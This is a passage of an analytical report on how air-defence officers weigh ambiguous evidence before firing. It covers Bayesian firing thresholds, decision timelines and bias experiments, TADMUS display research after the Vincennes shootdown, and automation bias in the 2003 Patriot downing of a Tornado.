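Nobody knows the prior, but people who disagree sharply about it would still agree to hold fire if they had the correct reading. That reading gives a 0.2% probability of a threat with a prior of 1 in 100, and 5% with a prior of 1 in 5. The prior matters a lot when the reading is wrong, because the misread descent gives 17% and 83% for the same priors.

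The prior must also be for the hypothesis the reviewer is judging. Most of the aircraft that American ships challenged in the Gulf were Iranian military aircraft, which is a reason to think the next one challenged is military but a much weaker reason to think it is attacking.

A single probability can also obscure a lack of evidence. A probability of 50 per cent might reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that automated identification must convey ambiguity and ignorance as well as uncertainty, because the evidence is often sparse.

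### How probable an attack must be before firing

Firing on a harmless aircraft has a cost, and so does holding fire against an attacker. If p is the probability of attack, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong shot. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × the cost of a wrongly withheld shot. Firing is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a wrong shot ÷ (cost of a wrong shot + cost of a wrongly withheld shot)

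If we count only lives lost, the threshold depends on how many people might be on the aircraft and how many an attack would kill. Flight 655 carried about 290 people, and the attack on the Stark killed 37, so the captain should fire only if the probability that the aircraft is attacking is above 89%. If an attack would instead kill 300 people on his ship, the threshold falls to 49%, and the 51% probability based on the misread descent is just enough to justify firing. The correct reading gives a probability of 1%, far below both thresholds.

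The expected harm from holding fire should include only what the shot would have prevented. If the ship's close-in gun would stop half of such attacks anyway, the expected loss falls from 37 lives to 18.5, and the threshold rises from 89% to 94%.

If a harmless contact would be a jet with two people in it, the threshold against 37 lives drops to 5%, so a captain following the formula would fire on a silent aircraft that was 90% likely to be harmless. Few commanders would accept that if the jet might be one of their own. They may be counting other losses, such as trust between pilots and ships, or they may reject the idea of adding up lives in this way. The formula can't settle that, but somebody has to state the losses to use it.

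Fear of an attack can legitimately lower the threshold for firing. In terms of the formula, the rules revised after the attack on the Stark lowered it by treating a withheld shot as more harmful. People can argue about whether that was wise, but a lower threshold is no reason for an operator to read an altitude differently.

### How many seconds are left

A captain can often wait for another reading before deciding, which the threshold does not account for. How long he can wait depends mostly on distance and speed. The time available is how long a missile takes to fly from where the ship detects it to where an interceptor must meet it, minus the time needed to form a track, launch the interceptor and fly it to that point.

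*Defense Acquisitions*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists more than 100 existing and projected varieties of anti-ship cruise missile. They include subsonic, supersonic and sea-skimming missiles, with ranges up to about 185 miles (160 nautical miles). Sound travels about 11 nautical miles a minute near the surface, so a fast subsonic missile might cover about 10 nautical miles a minute, and one flying at twice the speed of sound about 22. If another aircraft or ship spotted a launch 160 nautical miles from the target, the subsonic missile would take about 16 minutes to arrive and the supersonic one a little over seven.

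A ship's own radar would normally detect a sea-skimming missile much later, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar 60 feet above the water can detect a missile flying at 20 feet when it is about 15 nautical miles away. For illustration, the table assumes that the interceptor must meet the missile three nautical miles from the ship and that forming a track takes 10 seconds. The interceptor's flight time is scaled down from that of the Vincennes's missiles, which took 21 seconds to cover about eight miles.

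| | Subsonic, 10 nautical miles a minute | Supersonic, 22 nautical miles a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 15 miles to 3 miles | 72 s | 33 s |
| Computer forms a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flies 3 miles | −8 s | −8 s |
| Left for the decision and the launch | 54 s | 15 s |
| Delay from key to launch, as on the Vincennes | −17 s | −17 s |
| Left for the decision | 37 s | None: 2 s too late |

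The supersonic missile is a little over twice as fast as the subsonic one, but it leaves the reviewer far less than half the time because the fixed delays stay the same. A newer ship may launch faster than the Vincennes did, but even with an instant launch, a reviewer facing the supersonic missile would have only 15 seconds. Earlier detection helps more than quicker thinking. Each extra nautical mile of warning adds six seconds against the subsonic missile and nearly three against the supersonic one.

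For Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for an officer to verify the launch and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Patriot therefore needs at least 50 seconds before it can fire, which is longer than the incoming supersonic missile's whole flight from the horizon.

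Ballistic missiles fly high, so radar can see them from further away, but they are faster still. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a television report, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper puts the speed of an anti-ship ballistic missile at about 3,000 miles an hour. Some of those held by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, can reach targets about 300 miles away. At a constant 3,000 miles an hour, a flight of that distance would take six minutes, but one of 60 miles would take only 72 seconds. In that time, the crew has to find the missile, work out where it is going and leave enough time for the interceptor to reach it. CBS News reports that destroyer crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

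Expectation can also shorten the time a crew believes it has. The Gettysburg's crew mistook returning jets for cruise missiles. A crew that thinks it sees a sea-skimming missile has to decide within a minute, while a friendly jet requires no hurry. Acting on the shorter deadline may be right, since the contact could be a missile. But if the identification is wrong, the crew loses time in which it might have discovered the mistake.

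### How evidence builds up, and what haste does to it

Psychologists often describe fast choices with a drift-diffusion model. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) describes the model for a choice between shooting and not shooting. A person starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each choice. Noisy evidence then pushes the person toward one boundary or the other, and the person decides when they reach one. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the push. The model also includes time for things other than deciding, such as moving a finger.

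This is close to applying Bayes' rule to each reading in turn. If position between the boundaries represents the logarithm of the odds, multiplying the odds by a given likelihood ratio moves the position by the same amount wherever it starts. A prior moves the starting point, and haste moves the boundaries closer together, so less evidence is enough. Expectancy bias is a change in the drift rate, which neither a prior nor haste should affect because it should depend only on the data.

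Even an unbiased officer may need a surprisingly long time to overcome a strong prior. Suppose he starts at 4 to 1 that a track is hostile, and every five seconds he gets a reading that favours "friend" by 1.5 to 1. The probability that the track is hostile is still 64% after ten seconds and 54% after 15. Only the fourth reading, at 20 seconds, brings it below 50%, to 44%. In the supersonic case above, he would have run out of time with the track still rated as probably hostile, although every reading had favoured "friend".

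Real readings would not all agree. A display that points the right way 60% of the time provides a ratio of 1.5 to 1, so a friendly track would look hostile in two readings out of five. Suppose the officer fires when the odds that a track is hostile reach 5 to 1 and dismisses it when they fall to 1 to 5. If he starts at 4 to 1, one misleading reading is enough to make him fire, and he would eventually fire on about 66% of friendly tracks. If he waited for 20 to 1, he would fire on about 19% of them, but his average decision would take over 140 seconds instead of about 50, which may be more time than he has.

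Experiments support the idea that time pressure mainly lowers the amount of evidence people require before deciding. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, compared decisions made with and without pressure to be quick. Pressure lowered the amount of evidence people required but did not change their starting point or the rate at which they processed evidence (the drift rate). In an earlier study by Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people waited for more evidence when the time limit was longer. Blurring the pictures of guns lowered the drift rate, much as a noisy altitude reading would.

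Threat and uncertainty may push people further in the same direction. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* describes a shoot/don't-shoot task for military personnel. Participants leaned toward shooting when targets were harder to make out, so they hit more enemies but also more friends. The threat of an electric shock made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they were no worse at telling friend from enemy.

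### Experiments that changed what people expected

In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2019) randomly assigned 306 serving officers to hear one of three dispatch messages before they took a laser pistol into a video scenario. All three messages reported a possible trespasser. One group heard nothing more, another heard that he appeared to be holding a gun, and the third heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone. The man in the video then quickly pulled something from his pocket and pointed it at them.

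Of the officers who had heard nothing more, 28% shot the man when he pulled out a phone. The figure was 62% among those who heard the message about a gun and 6% among those who heard the message about a phone, according to the university's account, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). The gun message multiplied the odds of a shooting by about four, and the phone message divided them by about six.

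Other officers saw him pull out a gun. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* reports that all of them fired, whatever the dispatcher had told them. Taylor noticed, though only informally, that those who expected a phone fired much later, a delay that could have killed them in a real encounter.

Officers in the experiment gave the dispatcher's message great weight, but judging whether they gave it too much would require knowing how reliable they believed it to be. The message is evidence, and an officer who thinks such messages are usually right should need less persuading that he sees a gun. The results therefore do not establish Taylor's explanation that the wrong shots came from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for whatever supports a first impression. Each percentage is also based on only about 50 officers, each making one decision.

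Johnson and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They showed 102 students and 51 police officers pictures of men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the pictures, they saw a message saying that the man was armed. The message was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it would sometimes be wrong.

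After a false message, people shot unarmed men in 20% of cases, against 15% when there was no message about a weapon. That increase does not by itself show bias, because anyone who sensibly trusts a message that is right three times in four will sometimes be misled when it is wrong. Fitting the drift-diffusion model to people's choices and response times gave clearer evidence of bias. Sensible use of the message would have moved the starting point toward shooting, but the starting point moved slightly away, and the drift rate changed. Evidence for "shoot" accumulated faster when a correct message preceded a gun, and evidence for "don't shoot" accumulated more slowly when a false message preceded a harmless object.

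Expectancy bias predicts this pattern, which appeared in trained officers as well as students. This result depends on the model, though, and the movement of the starting point was odd enough that Johnson and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether they were measuring it properly. Drift may also legitimately change when some pictures are much clearer than others, because slow progress then suggests a poor picture, and a person should lean more on the prior as time passes.

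The second experiment changed the payoffs instead of the information. In one block of trials, 102 students earned 25 points for shooting an armed man and lost 5 for shooting an unarmed one. They earned 5 points for not shooting an unarmed man and lost 25 for not shooting an armed one. In the other block, the payoffs favoured holding fire by the same margin. Under the formula for the firing threshold, the students should have shot when the probability that the man was armed exceeded 17% in the first block and 83% in the second. They shot 39% of unarmed men in the first block and 21% in the second.

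The starting point moved toward shooting when the rewards favored shooting, as it should. But the drift rate changed too, so the rewards also affected how the students took in the pictures. The consequences of a mistake and the evidence about a target are separate terms in the formula, but people may not keep them separate. A commander who stresses the danger of holding fire may intend only to lower the threshold for firing, but may also change how operators take in the evidence.

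*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* found a similar pattern for another kind of expectation, in a more realistic setting. In the study, 659 Milwaukee officers used realistic handguns to respond to video scenes. They were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not acting antagonistically. The difference arose as the officers accumulated evidence, and they showed no initial bias toward shooting.

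Mitchell and Flin (2007) gave police officers either a threatening or a neutral briefing before a firearms simulation and found no significant effect on their decisions to shoot. Perhaps a general sense of threat matters less than a specific claim about what a person is holding. If so, telling a reviewer "possible F-14" is more dangerous than telling them "expect trouble this weekend".

### How far the results apply to air defence

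The percentages do not carry over from police officers to crews, because an officer sees an object for a moment and decides alone, while a crew can read an altitude twice and compare notes over several minutes. Numbers on a display should also be harder to misperceive than a dark object in a hand, and operators on the Vincennes did broadcast correct altitudes after others had called the aircraft an F-14. But a captain seldom sees the data himself, and each person who relays a report can add the same expectation to it again.

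Two experiments used tasks closer to those on a warship. In *The Effects of Cognitive Style and Prior Information on Multi-Stage Decisionmaking*, Entin, James and colleagues (1987) asked people to tell a missile attack from a missile test using a series of imperfect reports. They varied the prior, which was how likely an attack was from a given launch site, and the data, which was the missile's heat reading. People relied heavily on the prior and turned to the heat reading mainly when the prior was weak. Relying on a strong prior can be correct, but someone who consults the data only when the prior is weak will miss the times when the data should outweigh a strong one.

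In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman gave experienced Patriot officers the same information in different orders in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas. Both individuals and two-person teams could reach different conclusions depending on the order. This is unusually clear evidence of an error because nobody needs to know the right prior to detect it. Multiplying the odds by 2 and by one-tenth gives the same answer in either order, so the order should make no difference unless it carries information itself.

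Adelman found that officers gave more weight to earlier information when they could explain away what came later, and more weight to the later information otherwise. A civil transponder code is easy to explain away, because a fighter can transmit one. The Vincennes's crew first had a civil code and later a report of a military code, and they relied on the military one.

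## How to show an ambiguous track to an officer

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly recorded Flight 655 as climbing, but the ship's captain fired after hearing that the aircraft was descending. On 19 August, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the recommendations of the Department of Defense investigation. He told reporters that the Navy would modify the devices that showed cruiser crews information on approaching targets and would give Aegis operators psychological tests (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). Eight years later, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) pointed out that officers using conventional displays still had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

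TADMUS was a Navy research programme on how officers make decisions in air defence, and how displays and training could help them. Martin Tolcott, a former head of psychological research at the Office of Naval Research, describes its origins in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). The Navy started the programme partly because the USS Stark had not defended itself against an attacker and the USS Vincennes had fired on an airliner. The programme had to address both mistakes, since a display that only made officers slower to fire would have made another failure like the Stark's more likely.

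The researchers gave officers too little time, too much work and ambiguous data, and planned to add noise and sleep loss. They did not try to frighten anyone, so their results apply more directly to overloaded officers than to frightened ones.

### How officers recognise a track

The Navy needed to know how officers used their existing displays before it could design better ones. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied the decisions that anti-air warfare officers make on an Aegis cruiser. They analysed 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do.

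In about 87% of the 103 judgments about what was happening, officers matched what they saw to a pattern they already knew. In the other 12 or 13% (later TADMUS papers differ on the figure), they built a story to explain facts that did not fit a known pattern. They compared possible actions in only about one case in 20. Of the 80 actions, 20 were meant to end the incident, 24 to put the ship in a better position, 22 to manage resources, and only 14 to get more information.

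Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes recognition-primed decision making, in which an officer notices features such as speed, course and place of origin, and recognises a kind of situation he has met before. He then has an idea of what the other side probably wants, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what action worked last time. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action and changes it if he foresees a problem. Expecting something to happen next is therefore part of an experienced officer's skill.

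Pattern matching goes wrong when harmless and hostile aircraft share the same features. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. With complete data, an officer would use about a dozen variables to judge a track, and two or three of them would not be enough. Flight 655 was below 10,000 feet for its first five minutes because it had just taken off, so its altitude alone matched the more threatening pattern. Its climb suggested otherwise, but an officer could see the climb only by comparing readings over time.

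Once an officer has a match, he may stop looking. In TADMUS simulations, some officers kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. Others judged a track by old intelligence or by what similar tracks had done.

An officer who has built a story around a first reading can also use it to explain away later evidence. The TADMUS researchers took their account of story building from the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, who found that jurors organise evidence into a narrative and then choose the verdict that fits it. A good story is coherent and covers most of the facts, and the person telling it can explain a contradictory fact by adding an assumption. On the Vincennes, an officer could explain a civil transponder code by assuming that a fighter was posing as an airliner. He could explain a steady climb by recalling the warning that a suicide attacker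 would behave normally until the last moment, and once he had accepted both explanations, almost nothing on the display could have changed his mind.

Klein and the TADMUS researchers still regarded recognition as expertise. The textbook alternative is to list every option, rate each on several weighted criteria and add up the scores, which takes time. The captain of the Vincennes had only three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, all while he was fighting gunboats. Experienced judgment can also be very accurate. Tolcott cites a study in which weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain and it rained very close to 70% of the time.

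Unlike forecasters, who find out the next day, air-defence officers often never learn whether they were right. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) note in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that many real encounters end with the aircraft flying away. An officer who thought it was an attacker that gave up and one who thought it was only a nuisance can both go on believing they were right. Such experience may make an officer faster and more confident without making him more accurate. The figures from Kaempf and colleagues show how often officers relied on recognition, but not how often they were right when they did.

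### Whether the order of evidence matters

If first impressions are hard to shift, the same facts may lead to different decisions when they arrive in a different order. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) found that under some conditions, but not all, the order changed both how Patriot officers at Fort Bliss identified an aircraft and their decisions about engaging it.

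Tolcott found a similar problem among US Army intelligence analysts asked to predict where an enemy would attack. The analysts initially chose different locations, then all received the same new information, and they tended to become more confident in their original choices. At least some of them must have misread the evidence, since the same facts cannot favour each of two rival locations over the other. Tolcott wrote that it was as if the analysts had distorted new information to fit their model of the enemy's plan, which is close to what the Navy's investigators called scenario fulfillment.

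In later experiments, a short briefing on biases in judgment reduced the effect, as did displays that made clear how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts also paid more attention to contrary evidence when they could choose what to ask about than when someone else chose the information for them. The senior officers on the Vincennes mostly relied on updates the coordinator had chosen. Tolcott's summary does not give the size of these effects, and the analysts were predicting a ground attack rather than deciding about an aircraft minutes away.

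In 1993, Barnett, Perrin and Walrath tested experienced naval air-defence personnel on their normal duties. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the results strongly supported the existence of confirmation bias and three other biases, including availability bias, which is giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind.

All this suggests keeping early and late evidence on the screen together, so that an officer does not have to rely on the first or last thing he heard. He may still explain away evidence he dislikes, even with the whole record in front of him.

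### What went wrong on the old displays

The TADMUS researchers built a simulator that copied six positions in an Aegis combat information center. In the first ten sessions, observers counted 148 errors. The most common error was losing track of the overall situation, which happened 33 times. In 21 cases, someone failed to act on a teammate's message. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one already declared hostile, much like the confusion that the captain of the Vincennes blamed for the shootdown.

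The researchers then tested six pairs, each playing a captain and a tactical action officer, in four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or vessels that needed attention, plus background traffic. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range of nine to 22. The pairs took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

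Most of the errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship against an aircraft that had come within firing range. Only two were wrong engagements, both of Mirage F-1 fighters. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers had skipped identification in one case and warnings in the other, but the targets may have been legitimate. The study is therefore much better evidence of how officers miss threats than of why they shoot at airliners.

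Morrison and colleagues report that officers in these tests sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, an error very close to what happened on the Vincennes. They also sometimes remembered an approaching aircraft as moving away, and they confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so officers can evidently confuse a climb with a descent without fearing for their lives. The tests do not rule out expectation as a cause, since the scenarios were full of possible threats.

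Hutchins and colleagues argue that the Vincennes crew missed the airliner's climb because no display showed a history of its altitude. To tell whether a track was climbing or descending, an officer switching among three or four tracks in a minute had to remember, for example, that it had been at 14,000 feet, see that it was now at 10,000, and subtract. The lack of a history is only part of the explanation, since the captain's adviser relied on his colleagues' reports instead of checking the altitude read-out he did have.

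The simulations could not measure how far an operator's own expectations distort a report. Navy personnel working for the researchers filled the four supporting positions, where operators read the sensors and report to the officers, so the captain and the tactical action officer got their information from people who knew it was an experiment.

### The TADMUS display, part by part

The researchers designed a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer. They tested a version with six modules and then revised it. The top half of the screen was for quick decisions about a single track. The bottom half gave more detail about that track and listed others that needed attention.

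In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski planned to reduce clutter on the display by showing only tracks that might become important. By 1996 the designers had decided not to filter the data, and officers who tried early versions had said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire. The change was sensible because most background traffic in the Gulf is merchant shipping and commercial aircraft, and a filter that hides this traffic also hides the evidence that an unknown aircraft may be another airliner on a busy route.

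#### Track summary and track history

The track summary lists the current speed, course, altitude and range in labelled columns, along with the system's assessment of the track as a threat or a non-threat. The revised version adds an arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or level.

The track history module plots altitude against distance from the ship. The revised version replays the aircraft's path each time an officer selects the track. An officer can see at a glance that the line is rising, without remembering an earlier altitude.

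The hypothetical operator in the earlier calculation said "descending" one time in five regardless of the data. He would report 27% of harmless aircraft as descending, although only 9% are. If a plotted line reduced his lapses to one in 50, he would report 11%.

The same plot shows the range of the ship's weapons and the worst-case range of any weapons the aircraft might carry. This is useful against a fighter, but it may mislead an officer about an unidentified aircraft. An airliner has no weapons, so drawing a firing range around it treats it as an attacker. A designer could label the aircraft's weapon range as an assumption until someone identifies the aircraft.

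#### Response manager

This module shows planned actions, such as warning the aircraft or jamming its radar, as bars on a distance scale. Each bar runs from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches, and colours show what the crew has already done.

The designers had seen officers fail to act in the simulator and wanted to prevent this. But the planned actions depend on what officers think the target is. If they have mistaken an airliner for a fighter, the module will show them each step for dealing with a fighter, on time. The list would be safer if it also included actions that could reveal such a mistake.

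Officers seem to need such reminders. In the first ten simulator sessions, only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would change course to follow. Hutchins and Kowalski thought this turn would have provided critical evidence. A few teams pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but mostly as a step toward firing.

#### Basis for assessment

The basis for assessment module is aimed most directly at bias. An officer chooses a hypothesis, such as "threat" or "non-threat", and sees the evidence for and against it, along with the assumptions he would have to make to accept it. For example, he may have to assume that an aircraft is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption might prompt him to send a friendly aircraft to look.

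For Flight 655, the "threat" page could have listed the climb and the civil code as evidence against an attack, and "a fighter is imitating an airliner" as an assumption. Nobody told the captain that day that his case depended on this assumption. The list would have shown him that, though it would not have disproved the assumption.

#### Comparison with known profiles

This module shows eight features of a track, such as its radar emissions, as a row of coloured squares. Each colour shows whether a feature fits the typical values for a threat or a non-threat, does not fit them, or is unknown. An officer can move the cursor over a square to see details, such as the type of radar and the aircraft that carries it, without asking anyone.

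The squares make pattern matching faster, but they also encourage officers to count them, and some features are stronger evidence than others. Suppose five squares fit a threat, but each shows a fact that is only 1.2 times as likely for an attacker as for a harmless aircraft. A sixth shows a climb, which is ten times as likely for a harmless aircraft. If the facts are independent, the five weak signs together multiply the odds of an attack by about 2.5, and the climb divides them by 10. The odds fall to about a quarter of what they were, even though five of the six squares fit a threat.

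Officers in the tests did not much like this module or use it as intended, so the designers left it out of the revised display. Officers could still read the underlying data elsewhere.

#### Priority list and alerts

The last module ranks tracks by importance and shows the latest alert for each. The revised version turns the ranking into a row of buttons that reorder as priorities change, which is meant to stop an officer from fixating on one track. It also shows how old an alert is instead of when it was issued, so officers don't have to calculate its age.

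Ranking tracks is itself a judgment about which ones are dangerous. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers often settled a track's priority first and then interpreted other data in light of it. A wrong ranking, like the label "unknown assumed enemy" in 1988, could therefore bias how officers interpret everything that follows. Officers asked to be able to override the system's priorities and threat assessments.

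### What the simulator tests found

Eight experienced command teams tested the first version of the display. Each team went through four scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the display added, which made 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either arrangement. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many targets, little time and many ambiguous tracks. Every run began with a political and intelligence briefing.

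Observers checked once a minute what the captain and tactical action officer were looking at. On average, the officers were looking at the new display in 66% of checks, mostly at its upper half. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5.

At set times, the researchers also asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical tracks in the early and middle parts of the scenarios. There was no real difference in the late part, perhaps because the important tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The display made little difference to how many warnings they issued or how many aircraft they pointed fire-control radar at.

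The display reduced how much basic sensor data the officers exchanged by voice. In one case Hutchins and colleagues describe, a captain heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track history and immediately saw why. This habit is valuable because the captain was checking a colleague's judgment against the data. The captain of the Vincennes had no comparable display.

The detailed results of the study by Morrison and colleagues do not quite support its abstract's claim that teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. They show no overall difference in clarifying messages, which made up about 20% of the total in the tests. However, a smaller share of these messages were about speed, altitude or radar emissions, and a slightly larger share were about ambiguous orders, such as a wrong track number. This increase was not statistically significant,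 but it would be welcome if real.

Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on harmless or friendly aircraft, which is the biggest gap in their results. Officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for avoiding such mistakes, but their ratings are much weaker evidence than a count of wrong shots would be. The measured improvements were in noticing important tracks and defending against threats, so there is better evidence that the display would help prevent the Stark's error than the Vincennes's.

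The study also could not separate the effects of the modules, so the track history or the priority list alone might have produced the whole improvement. According to the paper, the module showing rival explanations would be especially valuable to less experienced officers, but the study tested only expert teams. Eight teams is also a small sample, particularly for detecting a rare event such as a mistaken decision to fire.

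### Verdict, evidence or rival explanations

A designer with limited space has to choose what an officer sees first. A verdict, such as "threat" or "engage", is the quickest to read but the hardest to check, because the officer has to work backward from the conclusion to the reasons. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment by Andre and Wickens in which people understood a system's state better when the display showed the situation than when it showed instructions. They also argue that an officer would want to go through a mental checklist of reasons before ordering an attack anyway, so a bare command saves less time than it seems to.

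Showing officers the evidence lets them form their own judgment, but they may still find what they expect in it. Showing rival explanations addresses that problem more directly, though it takes longer and officers can still choose the explanation they already prefer.

Software could also combine the evidence and show a probability. Tolcott describes an experimental US Army aid that applied Bayes' rule to intelligence reports. Analysts who used it were better than those who did not at telling which hypotheses were more likely. He also mentions a proposed air defence feature that would let a commander set the threshold for firing by choosing an acceptable ratio of hostile to friendly aircraft shot down.

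The TADMUS researchers avoided such methods, partly because people cannot set up the calculations in an emergency. That objection is weaker if engineers build the calculation into the software. But somebody still has to supply the prior and the likelihood of each piece of evidence, which is a harder problem. If the same intelligence warning has influenced several of those numbers, the calculation will count it several times, and the display will show the result as a precise figure.

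The TADMUS tests did not time the modules separately, but a rough calculation shows how much their reading times could differ. Suppose an officer needs two seconds to read a verdict and four to take in an altitude plot. Reading a dozen facts at two seconds each takes 24 seconds, and considering each fact under two explanations takes 48. The table compares these assumed times with the time available in three cases. In the earlier example, the officer has 15 seconds against the supersonic missile if the ship can launch instantly, and 37 seconds against the subsonic missile. The captain of the Vincennes had 220 seconds.

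| What the officer reads | Assumed time | Left from 15 s | Left from 37 s | Left from 220 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 2 s | 13 s | 35 s | 218 s |
| An altitude plot | 4 s | 11 s | 33 s | 216 s |
| A dozen facts | 24 s | None: 9 s too late | 13 s | 196 s |
| A dozen facts under two explanations | 48 s | None: 33 s too late | None: 11 s too late | 172 s |

These figures are for an officer with only one track to think about. The captain of the Vincennes was also fighting gunboats, so he probably did not get 48 uninterrupted seconds. Someone, perhaps an adviser with no other job, could still realistically have compared explanations in the time he had. A sea-skimming missile does not leave enough time for that, so officers would have to do most of that thinking before the missile appears, when they decide what the system should treat as a threat.

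The altitude plot's demands are acceptable in every column. It also addresses a mistake that officers made both on the Vincennes and in the simulator, without telling them what the aircraft is. A designer who can add only one thing to a verdict should probably choose this plot, and put it where the person with authority to fire is already looking.

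## How to present a machine's recommendation to its reviewer

An altitude plot shown beside a machine's verdict helps only if the officer still looks at it after reading the verdict. The verdict creates an expectation, as an intelligence briefing does, but is harder to set aside. A briefing describes a general danger, and the officer can ask whoever gave it how sure they are. The verdict is about the specific track he is reviewing, appears along with the data and often comes with a recommended action. It is also usually based on the same sensor readings he is about to check, so his check may only repeat the machine's analysis.

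People generally do better with a machine's advice than without it, as long as the advice is right. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes experiments in which people who were free to overrule an automated aid still did worse than people with no aid when the aid made a mistake. Pilots put too much trust in systems such as engine-fire detectors even when they knew the systems could fail.

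### How a Patriot crew came to fire on a British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down the second of two Royal Air Force Tornado jets flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which drew on the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

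The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its settings covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought the settings should have been much narrower and matched the known threat from Iraq.

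The battery's crew queried the aircraft's IFF and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had found it working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight. The battery could use IFF's encrypted mode, but it did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure could have disabled both modes.

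The silence probably looked like confirmation, but the computer had already used it as one of its criteria, so a crew that accepted the label and then also weighed the silence counted it twice. A display could help prevent this by marking which checks the computer has already used.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. For 12 years it had also trained Patriot officers mainly against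 ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. Hawley is an Army psychologist who reviewed the shootdowns for the general in charge of Army air defence. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the label was on the screen and the part of it in which the crew had to commit. The difference matters to a designer because in a minute the crew could have watched the flight path and called the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have read only the label and perhaps two or three figures.

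Coco notes that people often cite the Tornado shootdown as an example of automation bias. It fits if the term includes failing to search for evidence that the crew could have found. But the evidence in front of the crew mostly agreed with the computer, so even a more sceptical crew would have needed some other evidence to look at. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

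The crew might have been more sceptical if they had known the system's record. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that training and procedures never reflected this. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

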